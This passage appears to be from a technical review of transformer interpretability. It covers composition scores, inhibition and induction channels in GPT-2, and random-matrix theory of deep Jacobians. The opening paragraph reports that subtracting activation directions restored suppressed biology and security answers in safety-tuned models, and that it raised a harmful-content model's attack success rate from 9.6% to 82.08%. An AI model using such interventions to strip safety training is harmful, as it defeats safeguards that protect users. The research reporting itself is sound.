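Interventions also provide evidence about some of these directions. Subtracting the activations' components along selected directions restored 76.92% of the third model's original performance on biology questions and 38.61% on computer security, with little effect on general knowledge. Those directions were evidently involved in suppressing the answers, even though the monitor often missed the questions. In the model trained to block harmful content, the attack success rate rose from 9.6% to 82.08%, but this also required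 an added prompt prefix. The intervention had the least effect on the Harry Potter model.

Zhong and Raghunathan then looked for unknown effects of fine-tuning in three published models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 label every direction from the ten conversations with the highest cosine and the ten with the lowest. Emoji appeared in the labels of 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen thus had the most emoji directions and used emoji most often, but OLMo used them over four times as often as Llama despite having fewer emoji directions. The test also measured only the models' behaviour, so it doesn't show that the labelled directions cause the emoji. Showing that would require removing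 the directions and checking whether the emoji disappear.

OLMo's developers published its fine-tuning data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check the labels against that data. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the sampled data, yet three directions had labels that mentioned them. Political content made up between 1.74% and 3.74%, but no direction had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some training data may not change a model's behaviour much, and they recommend behavioural tests as the main check on the labels.

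## Can the weights alone show which layers communicate?

A component's output affects the rest of the network only if a later component reads from the direction it was written to. The later component receives the sum of everything written to the residual stream before it. To isolate the influence of one earlier component, an analyst can multiply that component's write matrix by the later component's read matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this product virtual weights, because it acts like a direct connection between the two components even if many layers lie between them. It can be computed from the weights alone, without running the model on any text.

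GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair has a virtual weight matrix with almost 600,000 entries, so researchers need a way to summarize these matrices.

### The composition score

If W is the matrix the earlier component writes with and R is the matrix the later one reads with, the composition score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Dividing by the two norms removes the effect of the matrices' overall size. The score is 0 if the reader maps all of the writer's outputs to zero.

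For two attention heads, W is the earlier head's OV matrix. R depends on how the later head uses the information. The later head's attention scores have the form xᵀMy, where M is its QK matrix and x is the vector at the current position.

- Key composition uses R = M. The earlier head has changed y, which affects how much attention that position receives. A previous-token head influences an induction head in this way.
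- Query composition uses R = Mᵀ. The earlier head has changed x, which affects what the later head looks for.
- Value composition uses the later head's OV matrix as R. The earlier head has changed the content that the later head copies.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, rewrites the score in terms of singular directions. Let the singular value decompositions be R = UΣVᵀ and W = ASBᵀ, so that RW = UΣ(VᵀA)SBᵀ. The outer matrices U and Bᵀ leave the Frobenius norm unchanged. The entries of the part between them are σₖ sₗ cos θₖₗ, where θₖₗ is the angle between the reader's k-th input direction and the writer's l-th output direction. Squaring these entries, adding them up and dividing by the squared norms gives

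C² = Σₖ Σₗ pₖ qₗ cos² θₖₗ,

where pₖ is direction k's share of the reader's squared singular values and qₗ is direction l's share of the writer's. Each set of shares sums to one, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines.

The score can therefore reach 1 only if each component uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. If two heads use the same 64 directions with equal strength, C² is only 1/64, because each direction matches one direction in the other head and is orthogonal to the other 63. The score also doesn't depend on sign. Reversing the sign of every entry in the earlier head's OV matrix would leave C unchanged, but the head's output would then reduce attention where it previously increased it.

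### One shared direction among 64

The null model for the composition score keeps the singular values of both matrices and rotates one matrix at random. A unit vector's squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random rotation favours no axis, so each squared cosine has an expected value of 1/d. The square of the composition score, C², is a weighted average of these squared cosines, so its expected value is also exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values are. In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, this is about 0.0013.

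The singular values do affect how much C² varies from one rotation to another. Wang gives a variance equivalent to

Var(C²) = 2(Σₖ pₖ² − 1/d)(Σₗ qₗ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2)).

The variance is larger when the weight is concentrated in a few directions.

Suppose two heads each use 64 directions equally and share exactly one, while the other 63 in each head are randomly oriented relative to those in the other head. The shared direction contributes 1/64² to C². The remaining 63 × 63 pairs have an average squared cosine of 1/767, so they contribute about 5.2/64². The total is roughly 0.0015, so sharing one direction exactly raises C² only 16% above chance.

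The standard deviation under the null model is about 0.000026, so this pair is still 7.8 standard deviations above the mean. But trained heads are rarely oriented at random. Among the pairs in GPT-2 Small that score at least two standard deviations above chance for key composition, Wang found a median of 16 standard deviations, so our pair would not stand out. A pair with no shared direction could also have the same score if its squared cosines were all 16% larger than chance.

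The shared direction becomes obvious if we split the writer's matrix into its 64 singular terms and score each one separately. The matching term has a C² of 1/64 (about 0.0156), which is 12 times the chance level and about 65 standard deviations above it. The other terms stay near chance, at about 0.0013. Scoring the whole matrix almost hides the channel because it averages the matching pair of directions with thousands of unrelated pairs.

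### The inhibition channel in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) ran into this problem in *Talking Heads* with heads that earlier researchers had linked by intervention. Their main example was GPT-2 Small's circuit for the indirect-object task, with "John" as the repeated name and "Mary" as the answer. A duplicate-token head, 3.0, detects that "John" occurs twice. Four inhibition heads use this to turn the attention of a mover head, 9.9, away from "John", so it copies "Mary". The whole-matrix composition scores of these heads were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

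Scoring the singular terms separately gave a much clearer result. For query composition with the mover head, one of the 64 terms of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above their average. A single term also dominated in each of the other inhibition heads. The duplicate-token head had two dominant terms for value composition with the inhibition heads. On long sequences of random tokens, the head's outputs along the directions of these two terms separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well.

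To test whether the model used the inhibition channels, Merullo and colleagues set the singular value of one term to zero and measured the difference between the mover head's attention to "Mary" and to the first "John". Removing the term with the highest composition score from one head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, though it had little effect in head 7.3. The reductions were modest partly because the other inhibition heads were still working. In another test, the researchers kept only one term in every inhibition head. The difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring terms, and to 0.04 when they kept the terms with the largest singular values. The composition score identified useful directions that ranking by singular value would have missed.

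The signal in the channel is about a name's position rather than its identity. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its singular vector, which contains no information about the names in the prompt. For head 8.10, changing the multiplier one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and changing it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct.

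They also exchanged the signals between pairs of prompts that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the correct name's average lead in the final scores, leaving the two names almost tied, and changed the prediction to the other name in 35% of cases. The directions found from the weights were not optimized on the task. A direction that other researchers had optimized for this purpose did only somewhat better, removing 111.5% of the lead, which put the other name ahead on average, and changing the prediction in 45.1% of cases.

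### Finding the missing item in a list

The same channel also has a role when there are more than two candidates. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a list of objects to buy, then a shuffled list with one object missing, and asked it for the missing one. They created 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. The model tended to choose the last object in the first list, and its accuracy fell as the lists grew.

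Adjusting one inhibition term could direct the mover head only to the first or last object. With three terms, the researchers could also direct it to the objects in between. They tried values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 for each term and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space selected different positions in the list. As lists got longer, the regions shrank, and at around nine or ten objects they began to break up. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this crowding is one reason the model fails on long lists.

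Setting the three terms to values suited to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. The intervention shows that the channel can control which object the model chooses and that GPT-2 often fails to set the channel correctly. But it required knowing where the correct answer was, so it doesn't provide a way to make the model solve the task on its own.

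### Why key composition had no dominant term

Merullo and colleagues examined key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 and found no term that stood out. Wang, however, used whole-matrix scores and found that, of all the attention heads, 4.11 writes most strongly into the keys of every induction head in the model.

The two results are compatible if the signal is spread over many directions. An induction head has to recognize any token, so the previous-token head must pass on enough information to distinguish tens of thousands of them. If the two heads shared all 64 directions equally, the whole-matrix C² would be 12 times the chance level, but every singular term would have the same score, so none would stand out. An inhibition head that only has to indicate the first or second name can use a single direction. Decomposition therefore helps most with signals that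 use few directions, and an analyst who relied on it alone could miss a signal spread over many.

Decomposition can also suggest connections that no one has described. When Merullo and colleagues searched for terms that compose with mover head 9.9, head 8.3, whose function was unknown, scored highest. In prompts such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", this head put about 35% of its attention on a noun that suited the verb, compared with about 5% on an unsuitable one. Adding a large multiple of its dominant direction to the stream raised the mover head's average attention to the relevant token from 9% to 12%, but the effect varied between examples. The researchers used the weights to pick out the head, but they needed text to form a hypothesis about what it did, and the intervention supported that hypothesis only weakly.

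### Which directions does a prompt use?

A head may use different singular directions for different inputs, which a fixed score can't show. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, therefore combined the weights with activations. They split the attention score between two positions into one contribution from each singular term of the QK matrix,

xᵀMy = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y),

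after adding the biases to the matrix as Ahmad and colleagues did. Some of the 64 contributions are positive and others are negative. The method discards the largest possible set of terms whose sum is not above zero and treats the rest as the signal. If the contributions were 10, 6, 3, 1, −2 and −2, the last four would cancel, leaving 10 and 6.

This usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The small number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule can produce sparse results from noise. If 64 independent Gaussian contributions had a total one standard deviation above zero, the rule would typically keep only four or five of them. The same terms also recurred across prompts, which is more informative. Head 8.6 consistently used about six, and the attention of previous-token head 4.11 depended mainly on one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected for a head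 that has to compare whole tokens.

Franco and Crovella then traced the indirect-object circuit backwards from three mover heads over 256 prompts. For each head, they measured how much every earlier head wrote along the signal directions and kept the smallest set of heads that accounted for at least 70% of the total. They repeated this for any head in that set that put more than half of its attention on one token. When they used all 64 directions instead, many heads appeared to contribute and the known connections were hard to see.

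When the researchers kept only the most frequent connections, the trace contained 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads in the published circuit that could have appeared. The other ten may be errors or heads that earlier work had missed. Head 2.8, an active head that earlier work had not discussed, attends to the verb in the prompt and feeds both the previous-token head and an inhibition head.

Interventions supported many of the connections. Removing the signal from one connection usually reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one, and doubling the signal usually increased it. These interventions barely changed the residual vectors, which typically had a cosine similarity above 0.999 before and after. But for some connections into mover head 9.6, removing the signal lowered the head's attention score as expected yet improved the model's answers. The trace had correctly identified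 what influenced the head, but the head's effect on the final answer depended on other parts of the model. The method also ignored MLP layers and the negative contributions that help determine when a head does not attend.

### Scoring every pair

Wang calculated composition scores for every possible connection in seven models, without first choosing a behaviour to study. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo 125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The scores cover attention heads, individual MLP neurons, and the matrices that connect the residual stream to tokens and positions. GPT-2 Small has about 630 million possible connections, and the largest of these Pythia models has about 130 billion.

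Such a calculation is feasible because a head's matrices have low rank. For key composition, the numerator of C² is the trace of XᵀG_QXG_V, where X = W_KᵀW_O, G_Q = W_QᵀW_Q and G_V = W_VᵀW_V. W_Q and W_K are the later head's query and key matrices, and W_V and W_O are the earlier head's value and output matrices. In GPT-2 Small, X, G_Q and G_V are only 64 by 64. One consumer graphics card computed the map for GPT-2 Small in 15 seconds and for Pythia 6.9B in 11 minutes.

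The table shows the share of head pairs that scored at least two standard deviations above or below the random-rotation mean in some of these models.

| Model | Key: above / below | Query: above / below | Value: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 Small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 Large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
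| Pythia 160M | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In each trained model, 70 to 89% of head pairs scored far from chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. Many scored below chance, meaning the later head reads from directions the earlier head writes little to. In Pythia 160M, high scores for key and query composition appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, when no pairs were yet significantly low. By the end of training, the share of low scores had reached 27% for key composition and had risen from 7% to 63% for value composition. Wang leaves open why low scores are so common in value composition.

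These departures show that training organized the residual stream, but they don't imply that most heads communicate with each other. Nearly every head reads from the token embedding, for example. If components favour the same few directions for reasons like this, many pairs will score above chance without having a dedicated channel between them.

Wang therefore used a second null model, fitted to the scores of trained pairs, to find exceptional pairs. It compares each pair with others that have the same kind of composition and the same number of layers between them. The baseline is the group's median score, and the spread is estimated from the median distance to that baseline, so a few extreme scores have little influence. Wang then selected connections with a standard procedure meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. In GPT-2 Small, this selected 1,051 of 28,512 candidates,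 whereas a cutoff of two standard deviations above the random-rotation mean would have selected nearly half.

A false discovery in this procedure is a connection that is typical for its group, whether or not the model uses it. The method also assumes that real channels are rare. If most pairs in a group communicated, their scores would set the baseline and few would be selected. Because the map scores whole matrices, it could also miss a narrow channel like the one in the worked example.

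The share of head pairs with at least one selected connection was 6.4% for adjacent layers and 11 to 14% for layers seven or more apart. Because each distance has its own baseline, exceptional pairs are more common at long range, but distant heads do not necessarily have higher scores in general. Relative to chance, heads in layers 2 to 6 coupled most clearly with heads one to three layers later, while heads in layer 0 coupled strongly with those in layers 10 and 11.

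### Channels that carry no traffic

A high composition score means that the later component would respond if the earlier one wrote along the shared directions. The earlier component may rarely do so, because real inputs don't contain all directions equally. An attention head's connection may also be strong in the weights but inactive on most texts if the head attends to the first token by default.

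Components between two layers can also interfere with their communication. According to Elhage and colleagues, information stays in the residual stream until another layer removes it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading a signal and writing its negative. Virtual weights leave out these intermediate steps. Layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each component reads it, adds a smaller uncertainty. Most of its effect can be folded into the weights, but one scale factor changes with the input.

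Rotary embeddings, which Pythia and many later models use, pose a further problem. They rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on their positions before the vectors are compared, so a head has a different effective QK matrix for each distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues say that this prevents a clean calculation of key and query composition. Wang calculates composition scores for Pythia from the product of the query and key matrices without the rotation, so strictly the scores describe a token attending to itself.

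For neurons, Wang checked whether strongly connected pairs were active together. The composition score of two neurons is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes to and the direction the other reads from. Chance would produce about 14 pairs above 0.2 in GPT-2 Small, but there are 140,927. The 2,066 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is consistent with direct communication, but two neurons can also be correlated because both respond to the same earlier feature. Distinguishing between these explanations requires interventions.

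### Freezing a community of heads

Wang divided the heads of GPT-2 Small into five communities, each with many selected connections among its members. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads identified by a behavioural test and two of the three mover heads from the indirect-object task. Wang built the map without behavioural data, but chose this community for the experiment because its likely function was already known.

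The test used a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy predicts the second block much better than the first, and the difference in loss is called the induction gain. In GPT-2 Small, the average loss fell from 12.61 nats in the first block to 0.21 in the second (a nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms). Wang then froze groups of heads by replacing their varying signals with an average.

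| Model | Heads in the community | Gain lost: five induction heads | Gain lost: whole community | Gain lost: random outside heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
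| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

The last column gives the median for five random groups of the same size as the community. A loss above 100% means the second block became harder to predict than the first.

The most striking evidence comes from GPT-2 Medium, where freezing the five heads with the clearest induction behaviour barely affected copying, but freezing the whole community almost eliminated it. The map had grouped the induction heads with others that could compensate for their absence. The GPT-Neo result provides little evidence, because freezing random heads was also very damaging. In Pythia 2.8B, the community contained 43% of the heads, so the experiment hardly narrows down where copying takes place.

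The GPT-2 Small results also show why a connection's strength can differ from its importance. Freezing previous-token head 4.11, the top-ranked writer into the induction heads' keys, removed only 1.9% of the gain. Freezing the 24 other community members, excluding the five induction heads, removed 13.5%, but freezing 4.11 along with those 24 removed 72.9%. Apparently, 4.11 and the 24 other heads can largely substitute for each other. The high composition score correctly identified 4.11 as relevant, but couldn't show that the model had a substitute for it.

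Random groups are a fairly easy comparison, because most heads have little to do with copying. A harder test would compare the community with the 30 heads that score highest on the behavioural test, to see whether the weights provide information that the behavioural test doesn't. Wang also tested only one function and did not investigate what the other four communities do, so we don't know whether the map divides heads by function in general.

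### Deleting two directions

Wang next looked for directions that many heads use. For each matrix X that a head reads or writes with, and for the token and position matrices, Wang computed XXᵀ, divided it by its trace so that every matrix had equal weight, and summed the results. The leading eigenvectors of the sum are the directions used most across these matrices. From the top ten, Wang selected the two whose connection to position was strongest relative to their connection to token identity, reasoning that copying requires a model to track positions.

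For GPT-2, this selection needs only the weights. Pythia has no position matrix, so Wang estimated one from the model's activations on random tokens. Wang then removed the two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the final scores. The table shows the share of induction gain lost after removing these two directions and after removing other pairs.

| Model | Directions from the map | Main activation directions | Largest coordinates | Main position directions |
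|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92.3% | 87.4% | 57.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5% | 88.5% | 71.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8% | 86.6% | −19.0% | 2.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8% | 42.0% | 35.4% | 32.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% | 84.5% | 36.5% | 68.1% |

The main activation directions are the two along which activations on ordinary text vary most, and the largest coordinates are the two with the largest activations. Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the gain. Only deleting the map's directions removed more than 80% of the gain in all six models. However, deleting the main activation directions removed more than deleting the map's directions did in GPT-2 Medium and Large, and deleting the position directions removed slightly more in Pythia 2.8B.

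We should interpret these figures differently because the same deletions also raised the loss on ordinary text, by the following amounts in nats.

| Model | Directions from the map | Main activation directions | Largest coordinates | Main position directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
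| Pythia 160M | 8.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.3 |

In GPT-2 Small, an increase of 1.6 nats makes the perplexity about five times as large, but the deletion affected copying much more than the prediction of random tokens. The loss rose from 0.25 to 11.89 on the repeated block and only from 12.56 to 12.84 on the first random block. In Pythia 6.9B, an increase of 8.6 nats multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000. A model this badly damaged can hardly predict text, so its failure to copy is poor evidence that the two directions are specific to induction.

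Choosing the directions also depended on knowing which function to look for. When Wang deleted the two leading eigenvectors in Pythia 160M without considering position, the induction gain fell by 46% rather than 95.8%. Position is useful for many tasks besides copying, so even the GPT-2 results show that induction needs these directions, but not that they serve induction alone. The study is a single-author preprint on models from 2019 to 2023 with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so the map's value for current language models is untested.

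## What does theory say about signals passing through many layers?

A composition score compares two components at a time, but a signal passes through every layer of a deep network. For layers with random weights, theorists can calculate how much the signal is likely to grow or shrink, which gives a null model for the Jacobian across many layers. For some simplified networks, they can also show why training aligns the directions one layer writes with those the next layer reads.

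### The growth factor

Consider a network without skip connections. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds biases and applies a nonlinear function φ to every coordinate. A small change in the input is multiplied by W, and then each coordinate is multiplied by the slope of φ at that neuron. If D is the diagonal matrix of these slopes, the Jacobian across L layers is

J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂D₁W₁.

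Suppose every layer has N neurons and independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ²/N. A change of length 1 then gives each coordinate of the product with W a variance of σ²/N, so the N coordinates have an expected squared length of σ². The slopes multiply this by their average square. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared length of a small change by about

χ = σ² E[φ′(h)²],

where h is the total input to a neuron. In a wide layer, h is approximately Gaussian, and its variance q can be calculated one layer at a time:

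q_new = σ² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and σ_b² is the variance of the biases. Physicists call this a mean-field calculation, because it replaces the individual neurons with their overall statistics. The variance often settles to a fixed value within a few layers, after which χ is the same in every layer.

Over L layers, the average squared length changes by a factor of χᴸ. For 50 layers, this factor is about 0.005 when χ is 0.9 and about 117 when χ is 1.1. Training signals travel backwards through the transpose of J, which has the same singular values, so they vanish or explode at the same rate. Similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer when χ is below 1 and move apart when it is above 1, in which case theorists call the network chaotic. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest, so χ = 1 requires σ² = 2.

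### Why an average of one is not enough

Setting χ to 1 fixes only the average of the squared singular values. If a matrix has squared singular values 2 and 0, their average is 1, but the matrix maps one of its two input directions to zero.

The imbalance gets worse with depth. For a single large Gaussian matrix with an average of 1, the squared singular values range from 0 to 4. For a product of L such matrices, the largest one tends to

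(L+1)^(L+1) / Lᴸ,

which is 6.75 for two matrices and about 137 for 50. This is far below 4⁵⁰, because the direction that one random matrix stretches most is rarely the direction that the next one stretches most. But since the average is still 1, most of the other singular values have to be very small.

A Jacobian across many layers can therefore have a low effective rank even if the network has learned nothing. A single random 768 × 768 matrix has an effective rank of about 466, while a product of 50 such matrices has an effective rank of about 23. The stable rank falls from 192 to less than 6. Anyone who compared the product with the Marchenko-Pastur law for a single matrix would mistake an effect of depth for learned structure.

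### Free probability

The spectrum of a product of matrices normally depends on how the output directions of each matrix line up with the input directions of the next. When these directions have no special relationship, a condition called freeness in free probability, the spectrum of the product depends only on the spectra of its factors.

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, used this theory to calculate the singular values of J. Let mₖ be the average k-th power of a matrix's squared singular values, and define

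M(y) = m₁/y + m₂/y² + m₃/y³ + ⋯.

If y(z) is the inverse of this function, the S-transform of the matrix is

S(z) = (1 + z) / (z y(z)).

The S-transform is useful because, for free matrices, the S-transform of a product is the product of the individual S-transforms. A square Gaussian matrix with an average squared singular value of 1 has S(z) = 1/(1 + z). For L of them, S(z) = (1 + z)^(−L), and solving for y gives

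y(z) = (1 + z)^(L+1) / z.

As z increases from zero, y falls from infinity to a minimum at z = 1/L. This minimum is the upper edge of the spectrum, so substituting 1/L for z gives the largest squared singular value.

The slope matrices also have S-transforms, so the same method works for nonlinear networks. The table gives the theoretical values for 50 layers with χ = 1. Orthogonal weights are random matrices whose singular values are all equal. Hard tanh leaves inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged and clamps the rest to the nearer limit.

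| Network | Variance of the squared singular values | Largest squared singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian weights | 50 | 137 |
| ReLU, Gaussian weights | 100 | 272 |
| ReLU, orthogonal weights | 50 | 135 |
| Hard tanh, orthogonal weights, 2% of neurons clamped | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Linear, orthogonal weights | 0 | 1 |

The slopes depend on the weights, so freeness is not obvious. *Almost Sure Asymptotic Freeness of Neural Network Jacobian with Orthogonal Weights* (2019) proves it for very wide networks with orthogonal weights. Pennington and colleagues' predictions closely matched simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, and *Free Probability for predicting the performance of feed-forward fully connected neural networks* (2021) notes that the theory works even at relatively small widths.

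### Dynamical isometry

A network has dynamical isometry if all the singular values of its Jacobian are close to 1, so that every small change to the input keeps roughly the same length. Orthogonal weights achieve this exactly in a linear network. ReLU networks can't achieve it at large depth, because half of the activation slopes are zero however small the inputs are. With hard tanh, smaller inputs mean fewer clamped neurons, so orthogonal weights can keep the singular values close to 1.

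To test whether this matters for learning, Pennington and colleagues trained 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. All the networks started with χ = 1, so their singular values had the same mean square but different spreads. The most isometric tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Tanh and ReLU differ in other ways too, so comparing orthogonal with Gaussian weights is more informative. The theory correctly predicted a large advantage for orthogonal weights in tanh networks with σ² = 1.05, and little difference in tanh and ReLU networks with σ² = 2.

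Compared with networks that started with perfect isometry, those with slightly larger inputs, and so slightly more nonlinearity, kept their singular values closer together later in training and classified new images more accurately.

*The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2018) showed that some networks can stay well conditioned at any depth if the inputs to each layer are made smaller as the network's total depth increases. For one group of smooth nonlinear functions, with the variance of the squared singular values held at 0.25, the singular values ranged from 0.57 to 1.56 in the limit of infinite depth. The weights must be orthogonal, because any spread in their singular values builds up from layer to layer. Each layer also has to become almost linear, so the network's nonlinearity is spread over many layers.

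Dynamical isometry helps a network learn, but it can't be used to predict what the network will compute, because an isometric Jacobian preserves every direction equally, including those unnecessary for the task.

### Lyapunov exponents

The Lyapunov exponents of a product of L matrices are its average growth rates per layer. If sᵢ is the i-th largest singular value of the product, the corresponding exponent is

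λᵢ = (1/L) log sᵢ.

A direction with a negative exponent shrinks exponentially with depth. Hanin and Jiang (2025) proved in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices* that when both width and depth are large, the values sᵢ^(2/L) are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. In a network with n neurons per layer, the i-th exponent is therefore about ½ log(1 − i/n). The middle exponent is about −0.35, so the middle singular value is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ after 50 layers. Only about one singular value in twenty is larger than 1, according to the free-probability calculation.

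Earlier proofs let either the width or the depth go to infinity first. Hanin and Jiang's result holds however quickly the two grow relative to each other. It also covers non-Gaussian weights, as long as the entries have mean zero, the right variance, a finite fourth moment and a distribution without sharp spikes.

For products of complex Gaussian matrices, the statistics of the gaps between neighbouring singular values depend on the ratio of width to depth. The Wigner surmise, which describes the gaps in a single random matrix, therefore isn't a safe null model for a Jacobian across many layers.

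### What skip connections change

If each layer adds its output to its input, as in a transformer, the Jacobian becomes

J = (I + D_L W_L) ⋯ (I + D₁W₁).

A signal can now pass through a layer unchanged, so it no longer vanishes when the weights are small, but it can grow too large. If the added part multiplies the squared length of a small change by χ, the whole layer multiplies it by 1 + χ on average. With χ = 1, 50 layers would multiply it by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

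The solution is to divide the variance of the weights by the number of layers, L. If each layer adds only c/L, the total growth is (1 + c/L)ᴸ, which approaches eᶜ as the network gets deeper. *Spectrum concentration in deep residual learning* (2018) uses free probability to show that this scaling is necessary. Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues found in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) that, with this scaling, the spectrum of very wide and deep networks depends only on c. The nonlinear function affects the spectrum only by changing c. Their formula already matched simulations with 10 layers of 500 neurons.

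For c = 0.25, the predicted singular values lie between about 0.49 and 2.06 at any depth. In 768 dimensions, this gives a stable rank of about 233, compared with less than 6 for the product of 50 Gaussian matrices without skip connections. Whether a Jacobian's stable rank is evidence of non-random structure therefore depends on the null model. A stable rank of 6 would be ordinary in the network without skip connections, but strong evidence of non-random structure in the one with them.

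Tarnowski and colleagues also point out that initialization can distort comparisons between nonlinear functions. If two functions produce different values of c when the weights have the same variance, one network may learn faster just because it started with a better spectrum. They recommend adjusting the weights so that c is the same for both.

### Why training lines up adjacent layers

Random layers have unrelated singular directions, but training can align them. The clearest case is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by L matrices with no nonlinear functions in between. Let G be the derivative of the loss ℒ with respect to the whole product W_L ⋯ W₁. The chain rule gives

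∂ℒ/∂Wₖ = (W_L ⋯ Wₖ₊₁)ᵀ G (Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ.

It follows that

Wₖ₊₁ᵀ (∂ℒ/∂Wₖ₊₁) = (∂ℒ/∂Wₖ) Wₖᵀ,

because both sides equal (W_L ⋯ Wₖ₊₁)ᵀ G (Wₖ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ. In gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, each matrix moves in the direction opposite to its gradient. The products Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ and WₖWₖᵀ, known as Gram matrices, must then change at the same rate, so

Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ = constant.

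The eigenvectors of the first Gram matrix are the directions that layer k + 1 reads, and those of the second are the directions that layer k writes. If the weights start close to zero, the difference between the two matrices also starts close to zero and stays there while the weights grow. The matrices therefore become nearly equal, so the two layers have nearly the same singular values and layer k + 1 reads the directions that layer k writes.

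In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved a bound on this alignment for networks with a single output. The squared cosine between the leading directions of adjacent layers is at least 1 − B/s², where s is the later layer's largest singular value and B depends only on the initial weights. If B is 0.1, the squared cosine is at least 0.975 once s reaches 2.

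Ji and Telgarsky applied the bound to classification problems in which a flat boundary can separate the two classes. Larger weights can always reduce the loss further, so s increases without limit. Each layer approaches a rank-one matrix, and its leading direction aligns perfectly with those of its neighbours. With a standard classification loss and some further conditions on the data, the first layer's leading input direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. In this case, the singular vectors describe the network's entire computation. Ji and Telgarsky also saw a form of alignment in AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier, but describe the experiment as preliminary.

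The order in which directions appear is also predictable. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, found that such networks go through long plateaus followed by rapid improvements. A two-layer network with one weight per layer shows why. If the weights start equal, their product a follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where s is the strength of the correlation that the network has to learn. Learning is slow while a is small, speeds up, and then levels off as a approaches s. Starting from a = 0.001, the network is halfway to a correlation of strength 4 at time 1.04, but takes until 3.45 to get halfway to one of strength 1.

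In larger linear networks, each singular direction of the input-output correlation can follow such a curve, so the networks learn the strongest patterns first. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), this also reproduces some features of how children learn concepts, such as gradually separating broad categories into finer ones.

Nonlinear functions weaken the alignment argument. For ReLU layers, gradient flow preserves only the diagonal of the difference between the Gram matrices, which means that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights keep a fixed difference in squared length. The other entries of the Gram matrices need not match, though alignment can still develop if the task favours it.

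### The outlier from one gradient step

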